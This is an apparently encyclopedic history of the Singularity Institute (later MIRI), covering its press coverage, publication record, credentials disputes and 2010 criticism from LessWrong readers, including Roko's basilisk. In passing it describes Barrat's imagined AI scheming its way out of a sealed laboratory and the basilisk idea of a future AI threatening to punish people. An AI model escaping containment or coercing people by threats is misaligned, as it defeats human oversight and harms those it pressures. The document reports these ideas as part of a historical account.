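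Horgan named Vinge, Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec as his targets. His argument about the brain is strong against them, since uploading requires a very good understanding of brains. It hardly affects the institute's case, which did not require copying a brain. Yudkowsky compared building AI from neuroscience to building aeroplanes that look like birds. He was closer to Horgan than to Kurzweil on the calculation itself, since he and Horgan both thought that counting operations was little help in predicting when a machine would think.

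Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky the same month on Bloggingheads, a video conversation site. Horgan assumed that Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil, so Yudkowsky had to spend the conversation on Kurzweil's forecast. One reader of Yudkowsky's blog called Horgan a sloppy thinker but thought he had come across as more credible than Yudkowsky. The same reader warned Yudkowsky that he would face the charge of apocalyptic religion again and needed an answer that would persuade people outside the field.

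When Horgan repeated the charge in the Scientific American interview, Yudkowsky answered that one cannot forecast facts by psychoanalysing the people who predict them. He instead asked how much each improvement an AI makes to itself helps it find the next. Suppose each improvement lets it find another *k* times as large. If *k* stays above 1 for long enough, the improvements grow into an intelligence explosion. If *k* is below 1, they die away. With *k* at one half, for example, gains of 1, ½, ¼ and so on never add up to more than 2. Some people will find an explosion comforting or thrilling whatever *k* turns out to be, so their feelings are almost no evidence about its value. This does not show that *k* is above 1, but Horgan's essay on the brain did not address that question.

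Horgan continued his attacks without examining the institute any more closely. In 2009 he wrote the essay "Science Cult". In *Singularity Schtick* (Scientific American, 2010), he described the 2008 Summit, where he had debated Kurzweil, as "a revival meeting for the faithful", but did not mention that the institute had organized it.

### The Times, Maisonneuve and Time

Vance's article for the Times, the one that misled O'Neil, appeared in June 2010. Vance visited a NASA campus in California where about 40 people were taking a nine-day, $15,000 course at Singularity University. Google's Sergey Brin attended by steering a robot that showed his face on a screen. Kurzweil spoke of resurrecting his father from old letters, memories and DNA. Andrew Orlowski, a British journalist, described the Singularity as "rich people building a lifeboat and getting off the ship". The article presented Peter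 Thiel as a devotee but didn't mention that he was one of the Singularity Institute's main donors.

Vance's article gave half a sentence to the worry about uncontrolled AI. It named neither the institute nor Yudkowsky, so it made no errors about the institute. Salim Ismael (2010), replying for the university in *The New York Times explained*, called the article accurate but too narrow and clearly took it to be about his school. The harm came from readers who connected the article to the institute themselves. On LessWrong, one reader searched the article for the institute's name and didn't find it, and another had heard that nobody contacted Michael Anissimov, the person most likely to handle the institute's press. A third suggested that the institute might have to give up the word "Singularity" because it had come to mean utopian storytelling.

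Two months later, a writer for Maisonneuve covered the institute at length, which Vance had not done. The writer went to the 2009 Summit, talked to Vassar, and followed a critic, the futurist Jamais Cascio, to a rival meeting in the back room of a bar seventy blocks away. The article clearly explained why an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips might take people apart for their atoms without disliking them. Most magazines in those years printed less of the institute's argument.

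The history was less reliable. Maisonneuve reported that Yudkowsky set up the institute in 2000 with "a programmer called Tyler Emerson", but Emerson was not a founder and became executive director only in 2004. Maisonneuve also said that Yudkowsky was already worried in 2000 that a superintelligence might destroy what people care about, but he did not yet see the AI itself as a danger. The mistake about Emerson is trivial, but the one about Yudkowsky's motives hides the largest change in the institute's history and makes him look more consistent than he was.

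The writer's main criticism was political. Vassar had chided the writer for anthropomorphism, the habit of expecting a machine to behave like a person. The writer answered that nothing is more anthropomorphic than giving an AI "our values". This confuses expecting a machine to have human values with designing them into it, which the institute wanted to do precisely because it did not expect them to arise on their own. But the writer also asked who would choose the values, and pointed to Kurzweil, who advised the American military's research agency, and to Thiel's politics. Neither man was working on the theory of Friendly AI, but the question is still fair. The institute proposed having the machine work out what people would want if they knew more, and somebody would still have to decide how it should do that.

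The same article shows how people close to the institute could mislead a reporter. Ben Goertzel, whom Maisonneuve identified as an institute researcher, said in a hallway at the Summit that he would not hesitate to annihilate himself "in favour of some amazing superbeing". Readers would not learn from this remark that the institute existed to keep people from being replaced.

The cover of Time for 21 February 2011 read "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". Lev Grossman's article inside was a friendly profile of Kurzweil. It explained how Kurzweil plotted the computing power that $1,000 would buy, found that it had doubled steadily since 1900, and extended the curve to predict human-level machines by the end of the 2020s and the Singularity in 2045. Grossman had watched the 2010 Summit, where an android chatted with visitors and people handed out pamphlets about floating cities, and he called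 the atmosphere "a curious blend of Davos and UFO convention".

Grossman gave the institute a few sentences, mostly about Thiel and the Summit. One described its purpose as making sure that AI develops and that it is friendly, and he followed it with a joke that bringing a superior life-form into one's own biosphere is "a basic Darwinian error". In the joke, the machine is a rival species, but the institute's point was that a machine could use up what people need without being a rival or alive. Grossman also wrote that most serious critics asked whether a computer could truly be intelligent or conscious. That question matters much more to someone hoping to move into a computer than to someone afraid of what a very capable one might do.

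### The Observer and James Barrat

By 2012 some reporters had found the institute through readers of LessWrong rather than through Kurzweil. Nitasha Tiku's cover story for the New York Observer that July, "Faith, Hope, and Singularity: Entering the Matrix with New York's Futurist Set", was about New Yorkers who shaped their lives around the site and had begun to call themselves rationalists. It used the habits of this group of friends as a stand-in for the work of a research charity in California.

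The reader who opened the LessWrong discussion, also titled *Faith, Hope, and Singularity*, was disappointed by the story and did not think it accurately reflected the community. Another reader was more struck by Thiel's funding, and wrote that the secret of Yudkowsky's success was now clear, because a billionaire had paid for it "almost singlehandedly". That overstates Thiel's role, since he was one of several large donors in the early years. It was still reasonable for readers to want to know who paid, and some evidently had not known.

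The site handled the story badly. The opening post no longer linked to the article, which confused people who came to discuss it and could not find it. Readers objected in heavily upvoted comments. One commenter found the article, posted the link and asked Yudkowsky where the policy on "hatchet/tabloid reporting" was written, since a search had turned up only an old essay of his. Removing the link did nothing to show that the article was wrong, and it made a hostile article harder to check on a site devoted to checking beliefs against evidence.

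The documentary filmmaker James Barrat came closest to describing the institute as it described itself. His book *Our Final Invention* came out in October 2013, after the institute had changed its name. Barrat had interviewed Kurzweil years before and had shared some of his enthusiasm. For the book he talked to Yudkowsky, Vassar and others who feared that an advanced AI would be indifferent to people, and he contrasted their argument with Kurzweil's optimism. He also wrote about I. J. Good, who had claimed in 1965 that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. Barrat found that Good, in an autobiographical note of 1998, suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction".

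Barrat's book has the opposite weakness from the magazine stories. It opens with an imagined machine, the "Busy Child", that schemes its way out of a sealed laboratory, and Barrat took much of his view of the danger from people whose job was to warn of it. A reader could finish the book understanding the institute's argument but with little idea of whether the institute was good at working on the problem.

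### What the coverage was worth

Press coverage gave the institute a wide audience. In Time, Grossman called the Singularity "a serious hypothesis about the future of life on Earth", and the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, called the coverage prominent and generally favourable. Big Think repeated a description of the 2010 Summit as the leading forum for serious discussion of "incredible things to come". Reason's *The Singularity Goes Mainstream* pointed readers to the magazine's column on the 2009 Summit, "Will Our Robot Overlords Be Friendly?", a joking version of the institute's own question. Zimmer went to the Summit as a sceptic and called neuroscientists afterwards, expecting them to laugh. They did not, though none of those he visited took Kurzweil's own vision seriously, and he wrote that he had "taken a sip" of the Kool-Aid.

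Little of this coverage supports the institute's claims. The scientists in Zimmer's article were talking about drugs and brain implants, and Grossman was writing about Kurzweil's curves. The wealthy admirers reporters often listed are no better as evidence. Horgan argued against the Times that he knew smart, accomplished Catholics and Buddhists, but their faith did not make resurrection or reincarnation more credible.

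As a result, people who might have considered the institute's argument saw it presented as a promise of a good future. As late as October 2012, Mic's *Human Immortality* summed up the Summit's message as an inevitable future in which everyone lives forever. It also quoted the claim, made at the event, that solving friendly AI was "the key to saving the world", which makes little sense if the good future is inevitable. An AI researcher who knew the institute only from such reports would have had good reason to ignore it.

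The staff mostly corrected the record in their own essays and blogs, where few of the misled readers would look. Anissimov complained in the title of a 2007 blog post that the word "Singularity" had lost all meaning. Vassar argued with reporters in person. Readers and friends corrected O'Neil. The most effective change was the new name, adopted in January 2013, soon after the sale of the Summit to Singularity University. The Google employee told O'Neil's readers that it was meant to prevent exactly her mistake, while the other commenter attributed it to Kurzweil's side having in effect bought back the Singularity trademark. Both could be true. Yudkowsky gave up the word, telling Horgan that people had packed too many incompatible meanings into it.

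## Doubts about its research and credentials

By 2011, the Singularity Institute had produced about two dozen papers in eleven years, none of them published in a journal. It had posted most of them online itself or presented them at small conferences. Yudkowsky, who did most of the original thinking, had not attended high school or college. Critics usually cited the publication record and Yudkowsky's education together as reasons to think the research was not serious.

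In a November 2011 question to Luke Muehlhauser, *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor*, a LessWrong reader wrote that essentially no academics believed the institute did high-quality research. Yudkowsky had just told the Singularity Summit that building a Friendly AI mostly takes a rigorous understanding of AGI in general. The reader argued that, if so, people who work on AI should be able to recognise good work on it, but they were not recognising the institute's. The reader thought most of the institute's papers were high-level arguments that fell short of that standard. Ben Goertzel had made a similar complaint in 2010, when he attacked the institute's "scary idea".

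This version of the criticism does not depend on academic degrees, and neither did GiveWell's in a February 2011 interview whose record Open Philanthropy holds. GiveWell's interviewer saw little that was "impressive", and explained that the word meant doing something many people had tried and few had managed.

### What the institute published

The publication list that MIRI keeps today has 53 items from 2001 to 2013. These are the main ones:

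| Year | Work | Author | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | "Creating Friendly AI 1.0" | Yudkowsky | Self-published |
| 2004 | "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" | Yudkowsky | Self-published |
| 2007 | "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence" | Yudkowsky | Book chapter, Springer |
| 2008 | "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" | Yudkowsky | Book chapter, Oxford University Press |
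| 2010 | "Timeless Decision Theory" | Yudkowsky | Self-published |
| 2010 | "Superintelligence Does Not Imply Benevolence" | Fox, Shulman | Conference on computing and philosophy |
| 2011 | "Learning What to Value" | Dewey | Conference on AGI |
| 2012 | "How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?" | Shulman, Bostrom | *Journal of Consciousness Studies* |
| 2013 | "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" | Muehlhauser, Salamon | Book chapter, Springer |
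| 2013 | "Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence" | Yampolskiy, Fox | *Topoi*, a philosophy journal |
| 2013 | "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI" | Yudkowsky, Herreshoff | Self-published |

The next table counts all 53 by the form in which they first appeared. "Self-published" covers working papers, technical reports, drafts and papers on open archives without peer review.

| Year | Self-published | Conference | Book chapter | Journal | Total |
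|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2004 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2007 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2008 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2009 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2010 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2011 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2012 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| 2013 | 18 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 22 |
| Total | 29 | 14 | 6 | 4 | 53 |

The charge was accurate when critics made it, since the list has three items for the first seven years and no journal article before 2012. The list also makes the institute's record look a little better than it was. It includes two papers by Bill Hibbard, an outsider who thought the institute's approach was wrong, and omits embarrassing early documents such as "The Plan to Singularity", which Timelines records.

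The 2007 and 2008 chapters appeared in books edited by allies, Goertzel and Nick Bostrom respectively. The conference papers came out of a deliberate effort by Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman, who, according to notes at Open Philanthropy, were trying in early 2011 to get the group's ideas published in academia "wherever they might fit", partly to improve its prestige. Conferences count for more in computing than in most subjects because the best ones are harder to get into than many journals, but these were not among the best. Goertzel had organised the 2008 and 2009 AGI conferences while he was the institute's director of research.

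The jump in 2013 reflects a change in the kind of work. Most of that year's reports are short pieces of mathematics, many of them by newcomers such as Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares. The "Tiling Agents" draft, a typical example, is about an AI that rewrites itself and has to decide whether to trust its successor. One safe rule would be to accept only a successor whose actions it can prove to be good. But Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. An AI that follows the rule can therefore trust only successors that reason with a weaker system than its own, so each generation has to be weaker than the last. A logician can check whether that problem is real and whether a proposed solution works, which nobody could do with a forecast about superintelligence. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about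 MIRI strategy* (2013), Muehlhauser remarked that technical research got much more traction with academics than strategic research did.

### The comparison with Oxford

Bostrom had founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future, including the danger from AI. It was nearly as small as the Singularity Institute, so it makes a good comparison. In September 2011, Kaj Sotala (2011) compared the two in *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010* to work out where his donations would do more good. He was hardly hostile to the Singularity Institute, since he had written one of its 2010 conference papers.

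The Oxford group reported 22 journal articles, 34 book chapters and three books (two of them paperback editions) for those years. Sotala found 15 papers on the institute's website. Google Scholar, which counts citations generously, listed 59 for Oxford's journal articles and one for the institute's papers. Funding does not explain the gap, since the institute took in $628,000 in 2009 and Oxford about $711,000 in the year to September 2009. The institute paid three people, and Oxford had two research staff for half the period. Sotala judged Oxford's record "a lot more impressive overall", though less focused on AI.

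One article on cognitive enhancement, the use of drugs and other means to improve thinking, accounted for 39 of Oxford's 59 citations, and a draft of it had been online since 2006. The next most cited had five, and the remaining twenty articles had 15 between them. Papers that recent had hardly had time to collect citations, so the count is weak evidence of their quality or the institute's.

Oxford's lead was also mostly on other subjects. The Future of Humanity Institute lists articles on enhancement, the simulation argument, prediction markets and the ethics of health care, some of them by unpaid associates. It lists hardly any journal articles on the danger from AI between 2005 and 2011, and the closest is a reprint of an essay Bostrom first published in 2003. One commenter on Sotala's post complained that several of the Oxford researchers seemed to have no interest in existential risk.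 Shulman, who did care about existential risk, described the group's past hires as "some hits and some misses" in that respect.

But in 2012 the Oxford group published two papers on AI in a good journal, *Minds and Machines*. One was about controlling an AI that only answers questions. The other, Bostrom's "The Superintelligent Will", argued, as the institute had for years, that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal and would usually gather resources to pursue it. The institute's writers had put parts of this argument into a conference volume and a working paper in 2010. Bostrom's post at Oxford may have helped him, but his success is evidence against the idea that journals would not publish work on the subject. Someone at the institute could probably have published a similar article years earlier.

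Muehlhauser did not dispute the comparison. Under Sotala's post he called Oxford's productivity "rather incredible" and said he knew of no philosophy institute that had published so much original and important work so quickly. In July 2012, replying to Holden Karnofsky's criticisms, he wrote that his institute lacked Oxford's publishing productivity and the credibility Oxford had as part of a university. He argued that the two groups complemented each other, because an independent charity could do odd things that a university could not, such as recruiting mathematicians through Harry Potter fan fiction. This argument supports funding both groups, but it does not explain why the odd projects had to replace papers.

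Nobody outside the Singularity Institute refereed most of its papers. Refereeing mainly shows that somebody who did not work for the author has looked for mistakes. *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, Oxford's submission to Britain's national assessment of university research (the REF), offered the place of publication as evidence of quality, on the grounds that such journals do not print poor work. This is a weak argument, since journals often print poor work. The same document included better evidence, that the editors of *Risk Analysis* chose one of the papers as the best of its year.

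### "He doesn't have a PhD"

In *Is That Your True Rejection?* (2008), Yudkowsky answered people who dismissed his views on AI because he had no doctorate. He thought this was seldom their real reason. In his account, someone hears about superintelligence, is reminded of science fiction or a doomsday cult, and rejects the idea at once. When asked why, they look for a justification and find the missing degree. He pointed out that nobody mentioned his lack of a degree when he wrote about human rationality. He predicted that if he got a PhD, the same people would tell him to come back with tenure, and guessed that strangers start deferring to credentials on strange claims "somewhere around the Nobel Laureate level".

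Yudkowsky's one real example was Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology writer. Critics told Drexler to supply technical details or get a PhD. He spent six years doing both under the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, but Yudkowsky had never heard of any of those critics changing their minds.

This is a plausible account of how strangers react, but it is less convincing about experts. Robin Hanson replied under the essay that Yudkowsky should care much more about experts who could build on his work than about average people, and that it was relevant whether people with doctorates had reviewed his claims and what they had said. The Drexler case is also open to dispute. Another commenter wrote that chemists ignored the book because it did not address how anyone would synthesise the structures in it, which is the first thing a chemist would ask. If that is right, Drexler met the demand people had stated but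 not the one that mattered to the field. The difference between rationality and AI also has an innocent explanation, since on rationality Yudkowsky was largely explaining other people's published psychology, which a reader could look up, while on AI he was making new claims.

The best argument for a doctorate came from a commenter with scientific training, who said it is valuable because students build detailed models that fit all the data, test them, and watch them fail nine times out of ten. Yudkowsky's group ran no experiments, so it had little practice at this. A graduate student in computer vision replied that he spent his days writing software for sociologists. Another commenter noted that a doctorate could be evidence even if it taught nothing about AI, because if people who study for one usually stop believing in transhumanist ideas, someone who still believes in them afterwards has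 passed a test.

Yudkowsky was willing to take a PhD if he could just write and defend a thesis. He said he had a theory ready and would happily sit exams, but would not spend two years in a building for a piece of paper. A reader suggested a philosopher at the Australian National University, since Australian and British universities do not require coursework. MinibearRex reposted the essay in December 2012 as *Seq Rerun Is That Your True Rejection?*, and somebody asked whether anyone had made the offer. A commenter answered that the proposal had not gone through, but did not say why.

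### The unpublished theory and the essays

The theory he wanted to submit became the 2010 working paper "Timeless Decision Theory". It is the best evidence for the view that the institute did good research but failed to publish it properly.

It grew out of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice. A player faces two boxes. The open one holds $1,000. The closed one holds $1 million if a very reliable predictor foresaw that the player would take only that box, and nothing if it foresaw the player taking both. The predictor has already acted, so taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking only the closed one, and standard causal decision theory recommends it. Yet people who take both nearly always leave with only $1,000. If the predictor is right with probability *p*, taking only the closed box is worth *p* × $1,000,000 on average, and taking both is worth (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000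 + $1,000. Taking only the closed box is worth more whenever *p* is above 0.5005.

Yudkowsky argued that players should take one box, choosing as if they were determining the result of the calculation the predictor had already worked out. The problem is more realistic for machines than for people, because one program may be able to read another's code and predict what it will do.

In the November 2011 thread, Shulman wrote that David Chalmers and various other philosophers considered this decision theory work a major advance, and that Chalmers was frustrated that the institute had not done more to communicate it to philosophers. This is second-hand praise from an employee, but the complaint makes it more believable. Another participant thought the results so far were "so tenuous" that they mainly clarified the problem.

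Shulman conceded that the institute had no PhDs on its staff and was not well integrated with academia. He said it lacked technical work because Yudkowsky had spent several years on his essays and book, partly to recruit a bigger team, and was reluctant to release anything he thought would help someone build an AGI. Yudkowsky himself had said in 2008 that his work on decision theory would be hard to write up and that he might not get round to it unless it would earn him a degree.

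A reader observed that after several years the essays had not recruited a single full-time researcher on Friendly AI. Shulman replied that more and more talented mathematicians and computer scientists were showing interest, and some were doing PhDs in AI, but there was no core team for them to join. He was fairly confident that a competent team could be assembled with money from people he already knew, but much less confident about a world-class one. For comparison, he said that the Manhattan Project had 21 past or future Nobel laureates.

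Secrecy is harder to assess. Holding back work that would speed up a dangerous technology may be sensible, but, as with Yudkowsky's decision to write no code, outsiders could not tell whether the institute was being prudent or had nothing to show. This justification also covers only work on building an AGI, and most of the institute's beliefs were about why an AGI would be dangerous. When the institute was eleven years old, Muehlhauser said in the same thread that his new paper with Salamon was the first, apart from one by Chalmers, to set out much of the institute's key reasoning with the clarity of mainstream academic writing.

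One reader worried that the institute could be wrong about safety even if it became rigorous. Cryptographers have spent decades learning to prove that their systems are secure, and they still find mistakes in their proofs or discover that they defined "secure" wrongly. The reader thought a proof that an AI is Friendly would be more prone to both problems, because Friendliness is harder to define and nobody can safely test a design that might fail. Shulman hoped to build a small team that would abandon any line of work it could not show to be safe, but the reader thought the team might wrongly believe it had shown this.

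### Who took the work seriously

Karnofsky complained in 2012 that the institute lacked impressive endorsements. Muehlhauser agreed, adding that it had not tried very hard to get them, but he thought the leading AI textbook's discussion of AI risk and Friendly AI was better than such endorsements. The textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, gave these topics about three and a half pages in its latest edition at the time, by Yudkowsky's count. It covered Yudkowsky and Steve Omohundro, a researcher with similar concerns, and according to Muehlhauser it ignored machine ethics, a much larger and more established academic field.

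Russell and Norvig's discussion of Yudkowsky in their AI textbook is probably the strongest evidence in the institute's favor before 2014. They did not need the institute's approval, and they were writing for students who would go on to build AI. Their discussion supports the claim that Yudkowsky had raised a question worth teaching, but it is not evidence that his institute was making progress on the answer, which is what a donor would want to know.

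The endorsement from Google is weaker. In their 2011 conversation, Karnofsky and Tallinn said that Moshe Looks, whom Tallinn called Google's lead AGI developer, had told a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". Muehlhauser reportedly described Looks as a supporter. Both accounts come from the institute's side. In its February 2011 interview with GiveWell, the institute said that "a friend of the community" had joined Google's AGI team. If that was Looks, he was not an outsider persuaded by the papers.

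Some academics used the institute's work. Shulman named Evan Williams, a philosopher at Purdue University, whose dissertation names three inspirations, Mill's *On Liberty*, Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* and Yudkowsky's "Creating Friendly AI", and gives Yudkowsky the most space. Nick Beckstead, then a doctoral student in philosophy at Rutgers University, said that talking to the staff had greatly helped his research. Shulman called such people a non-negligible minority. Such examples are better evidence than citation counts for a group this young, but Shulman was an employee, and his list would not include academics who read the papers and thought little of them.

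People still link to the early essays. LessWrong's record of posts that refer to "Is That Your True Rejection?" includes "Tools for deferring gracefully" from November 2025 and a May 2026 notice for the 83rd meeting of a group that reads the Sequences together. Nearly all the links come from LessWrong or its sister site, the Effective Altruism Forum, so they are evidence of a loyal readership but reveal little about opinion outside it. MIRI has moved a long way from its early research. Three of its four papers for 2025 are about halting or governing AI development. One of these proposes an international agreement to prevent superintelligence, the sort of treaty that Yudkowsky and his colleagues rejected in 2010 as too hard to enforce.

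## Criticism from LessWrong readers in 2010

Some of the most detailed criticism of the institute came from readers of LessWrong, the site its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had started. They knew the institute's arguments well, and at least one of the critics was a donor. The criticism intensified in the summer of 2010, after Yudkowsky deleted a post.

### The deleted post

On 23 July 2010 a user called Roko posted a speculation that people later named "Roko's basilisk", after the mythical reptile that kills with a glance. He built it from two of Yudkowsky's ideas. One was timeless decision theory, his answer to Newcomb's problem. The other was "coherent extrapolated volition", his name for the proposal that a Friendly AI should do what people would want if they knew more. According to Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk*, the argument went roughly like this:

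1. An AI that wanted the best for humanity would want people to build it as soon as possible.
2. It could not act on the past. But people who correctly predicted that it would punish them for not helping would have a reason to help now.
3. So it might commit itself to punishing anyone who knew about existential risk and did not give all their disposable income to reducing it.
4. The threat would work best on people who had thought about it, so the AI would single them out. Merely reading the argument would therefore put someone in danger.

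Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI with that goal. Many later accounts reversed this and described him as urging readers to pay. When a commenter remarked that such threats would send a mob to storm the institute, Roko answered that he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks". Rob Bensinger, who worked for the renamed institute, included the exchange in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015).

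Commenters immediately objected that once the AI exists, people have either helped or not, so punishing them would use up resources for nothing. Yudkowsky thought this objection strong but not quite decisive, because decision theories like his let agents keep bargains that standard theory says they would break, and an agent that can bind itself to a promise can also bind itself to a threat. He put more weight on the difficulty of knowing whether the threat was real. A blackmailer would rather have people believe the threat than use resources to carry it out, so the victim would need very detailed knowledge of the machine to be sure it was not bluffing, and no human has that knowledge. He also thought the sensible policy was to ignore all such blackmail, which removes the reason to attempt it.

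Yudkowsky lost his temper at the time. Roko had mentioned that someone at the institute had had terrible nightmares about the idea. Yudkowsky called him an idiot, wrote part of his reply in capital letters, deleted the post and its comments, and banned the subject. He said he wanted to spare people nightmares and avoid giving "distant superintelligences a motive to follow through on blackmail". He added that he doubted anyone knew enough to be at risk.

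Some readers were appalled by the deletion. A few weeks later, a newcomer commented that a stranger who read about the episode would be irrational not to suspect "some loony cult thing". A longer-standing reader lowered his estimate of the institute's chances and seriously considered whether Yudkowsky had gone crazy. A defender compared the deletion to routine moderation on Hacker News, a programmers' forum, and asked how anyone unfamiliar with LessWrong would ever hear of it.

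People outside LessWrong heard of Roko's basilisk because discussion of it was banned on the site. Within months an anonymous editor had described the affair on RationalWiki, a site that criticises pseudoscience, and told readers that people on LessWrong "really do believe that". In 2012 the New York Observer printed a rumour that a reader had suffered a nervous breakdown, which seems to exaggerate earlier reports of nightmares. In 2014 Slate called the basilisk the most terrifying thought experiment of all time. The anthropologist Beth Singler later discussed it in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* as a case of "implicit religion", in which commitments outside any church take a religious form.

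Yudkowsky wrote on Reddit in 2014 that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko because he was shocked that Roko, who thought he had invented an idea that would get its readers tortured, had promptly published it. He said it had never occurred to him that Roko was right, but he was afraid that somebody might find a version that worked. He saw no reason to leave up an idea that he thought could do nobody any good.

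This fits most of what Yudkowsky wrote in 2010, when he was already saying that people should ignore blackmail. It fits his second reason for the ban less well, because that reason treats the danger as fairly real, and outsiders who thought he was frightened could cite his own words. They had much less reason to say that LessWrong's readers believed the argument. Gwern, a long-time contributor, reported that only a few took it very seriously, and Bensinger pointed out that no critic had ever produced an example of someone using it to raise money. Both were friends of the site, but the critics' only evidence was the moderation itself. Bensinger also blamed the ban for much of the mythology, because it kept readers who had rejected the argument from saying so. The site had lifted the ban by the time he wrote.

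The episode is better evidence of Yudkowsky's power over the site than of a cult. He could close a subject on his own authority, but he did not stop people from attacking him for it there. One user had announced that he would raise existential risk by 0.0001% in response to any censorship. When Yudkowsky deleted another post, this user claimed in *How to lose 100 karma in 6 hours* to have done it, which would mean about 7,000 expected deaths. There is no sign that he did so, but he had committed in advance to punishing people for something already done, which is the kind of threat Roko had imagined.

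Two other commenters checked LessWrong against the sociologist Eileen Barker's list of signs of a cult. One concluded that it was probably a cult. The other found that between two and four of the six signs applied, and that only one, a leadership fixed on a single goal, applied strongly. Lists like this can't settle much, because a sign such as letting a group shape one's view of reality fits the devoted readers of almost any writer.

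### Did Yudkowsky's self-regard hurt the cause?

In August a user called multifoliaterose, a graduate student in pure mathematics, published *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010). The student agreed that existential risk deserved far more attention but argued that Yudkowsky was making it less likely to get that attention.

The student argued that when listeners find a speaker's claim incredible, they think less of both the speaker and the cause, whether or not the claim is true, and that they react worst when the claim looks like a bid for status. Yudkowsky had said that if a meteorite hit him, Michael Vassar would take responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety", while Marcello Herreshoff, a colleague, would have the job of recognising another Eliezer Yudkowsky if one turned up. The student had met many clever people in graduate school, and most of those who had heard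 of Yudkowsky did not find him credible. They seemed less willing to think about existential risk than before they had heard of him. The student concluded that Yudkowsky's claims had raised existential risk, that a donation to the institute probably did net harm, and that donors should withhold money until the staff took more care. The student attributed all this to Yudkowsky's social naivety and did not suggest bad faith.

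The evidence came from one person's acquaintances, and it is a long step from "they think less of Yudkowsky" to "humanity is in more danger." Carl Shulman conceded that the institute had done the cause some harm but thought its overall effect was good. The student reported that Vassar thought people put off by such remarks were too irrational to be worth recruiting. The student did not find this credible and invited Vassar to correct the account if it was wrong. In a reply that appears to be his, Yudkowsky made a milder version of the same argument, saying he would rather have a few really good rationalists as allies than many mediocre ones who thought the idea was cool and did nothing.

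This policy is defensible for recruiting researchers, but harder to defend for a charity that depended on donations and whose staff, by 2011, were trying to publish in academic venues partly for the prestige. One commenter doubted that public opinion mattered much, since a small group of computer scientists would have to solve the problem. Another replied that funding agencies, politicians, companies and students choosing a career could all matter a lot.

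Vladimir Nesov, another regular, objected that changing how confident one appears is equivalent to lying. Others asked what Yudkowsky should say if a donor wanted to know whether his work was the most valuable in the world. The student replied that organisations commonly reveal some things only when asked, and later that giving one's reasons before one's conclusion is not lying. The second point seems right, since the order of an argument is not a claim about the world.

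The student went further on 19 August in *The Importance of Self-Doubt* (2010). A commenter, JRMayne, had read Yudkowsky as saying he was the most important person in human history. Yudkowsky replied without disputing that reading, and he did not respond when the student asked him for a disclaimer. The student took the silence as confirmation, wrote of "extreme delusions of grandeur", and saw unsettling parallels with Ayn Rand's followers. The student also admitted to having believed, in high school, in a personal mission from God to save the human race. After another reader pointed to an essay in which Yudkowsky had publicly doubted his own abilities, the student added a correction expressing much less confidence in the charge.

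One reply under that post argued that if the world is in danger, a Friendly AI is possible, and building one would save it, then anyone who contributes even slightly to building it is doing something more important than most people do. A person can reach that conclusion without vanity, because only one premise, that the person's work contributes, is about the person. The commenter thought Yudkowsky was overconfident on that premise, though less so than the student had suggested. The student agreed with almost all of this and added that any such researcher also depends on farmers, plumbers and teachers. The reply answers the charge of delusion, but a donor would still need evidence that the work contributed, and the institute had published little.

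By October the student had retracted much of the criticism. *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure* lists eight mistakes, including starting the series during the Singularity Summit, when the staff had no time to answer, and not showing a draft to anyone at the institute. Through long conversations with Shulman, the student had discovered "crucial misconceptions" about what the institute did. The student had low expectations only for the plan for Yudkowsky to build a Friendly AI with a dozen or fewer people, and thought his networking and advocacy might be very valuable. In 2014 the student added that the original picture had been somewhat unrepresentative, and that the concerns were legitimate but less important than they had seemed and no longer applied to MIRI.

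The *Reflections* also covered a dispute about transparency. The student had complained that the institute was not accountable, and Yvain, a popular writer on the site, asked what that meant in practice. He wrote that a charity fighting tuberculosis can count cases, but nobody could have measured the Manhattan Project in "cities destroyed per year" while it was under way. The student conceded that the complaint had been vague and that the post should have pointed to the questions Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell had already drafted for existential-risk charities.

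### A request for evidence

The student's series followed a post by another reader, Alexander Kruel, who wrote as XiXiDu. The post, *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, drew more than 500 comments. Kruel, who gave money to the institute, said he could not tell whether its claims were true and doubted that most of its supporters could either.

Alexander Kruel argued that the case for donating to the institute was a set of estimates that supported one another. He called it a castle in the air, because a story can be consistent and still be fiction. He objected that people were giving considerable sums although nobody outside the institute had reviewed the reasoning. He also asked why, if the danger was so clear, Vernor Vinge, Robin Hanson and Ray Kurzweil were not using all their influence to warn people, or at least giving the institute everything they had. He wondered, too, why AI researchers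 such as Marvin Minsky were not worried enough to signal their support.

Another reader put the worry in terms of probability. If a conclusion requires every step in an argument to hold, its probability is the product of the steps' probabilities, so ten steps that are each 90% likely give only about 35%. Defenders answered that the institute's case relied on alternatives rather than a series of required steps, since a hostile AI could do enormous damage through engineered viruses, molecular machines or hacked computers, and ruling out one route leaves the others. That is a good answer about the means of harm, but it doesn't address the earlier steps, because the danger still requires that machines surpass people, improve quickly and have bad goals.

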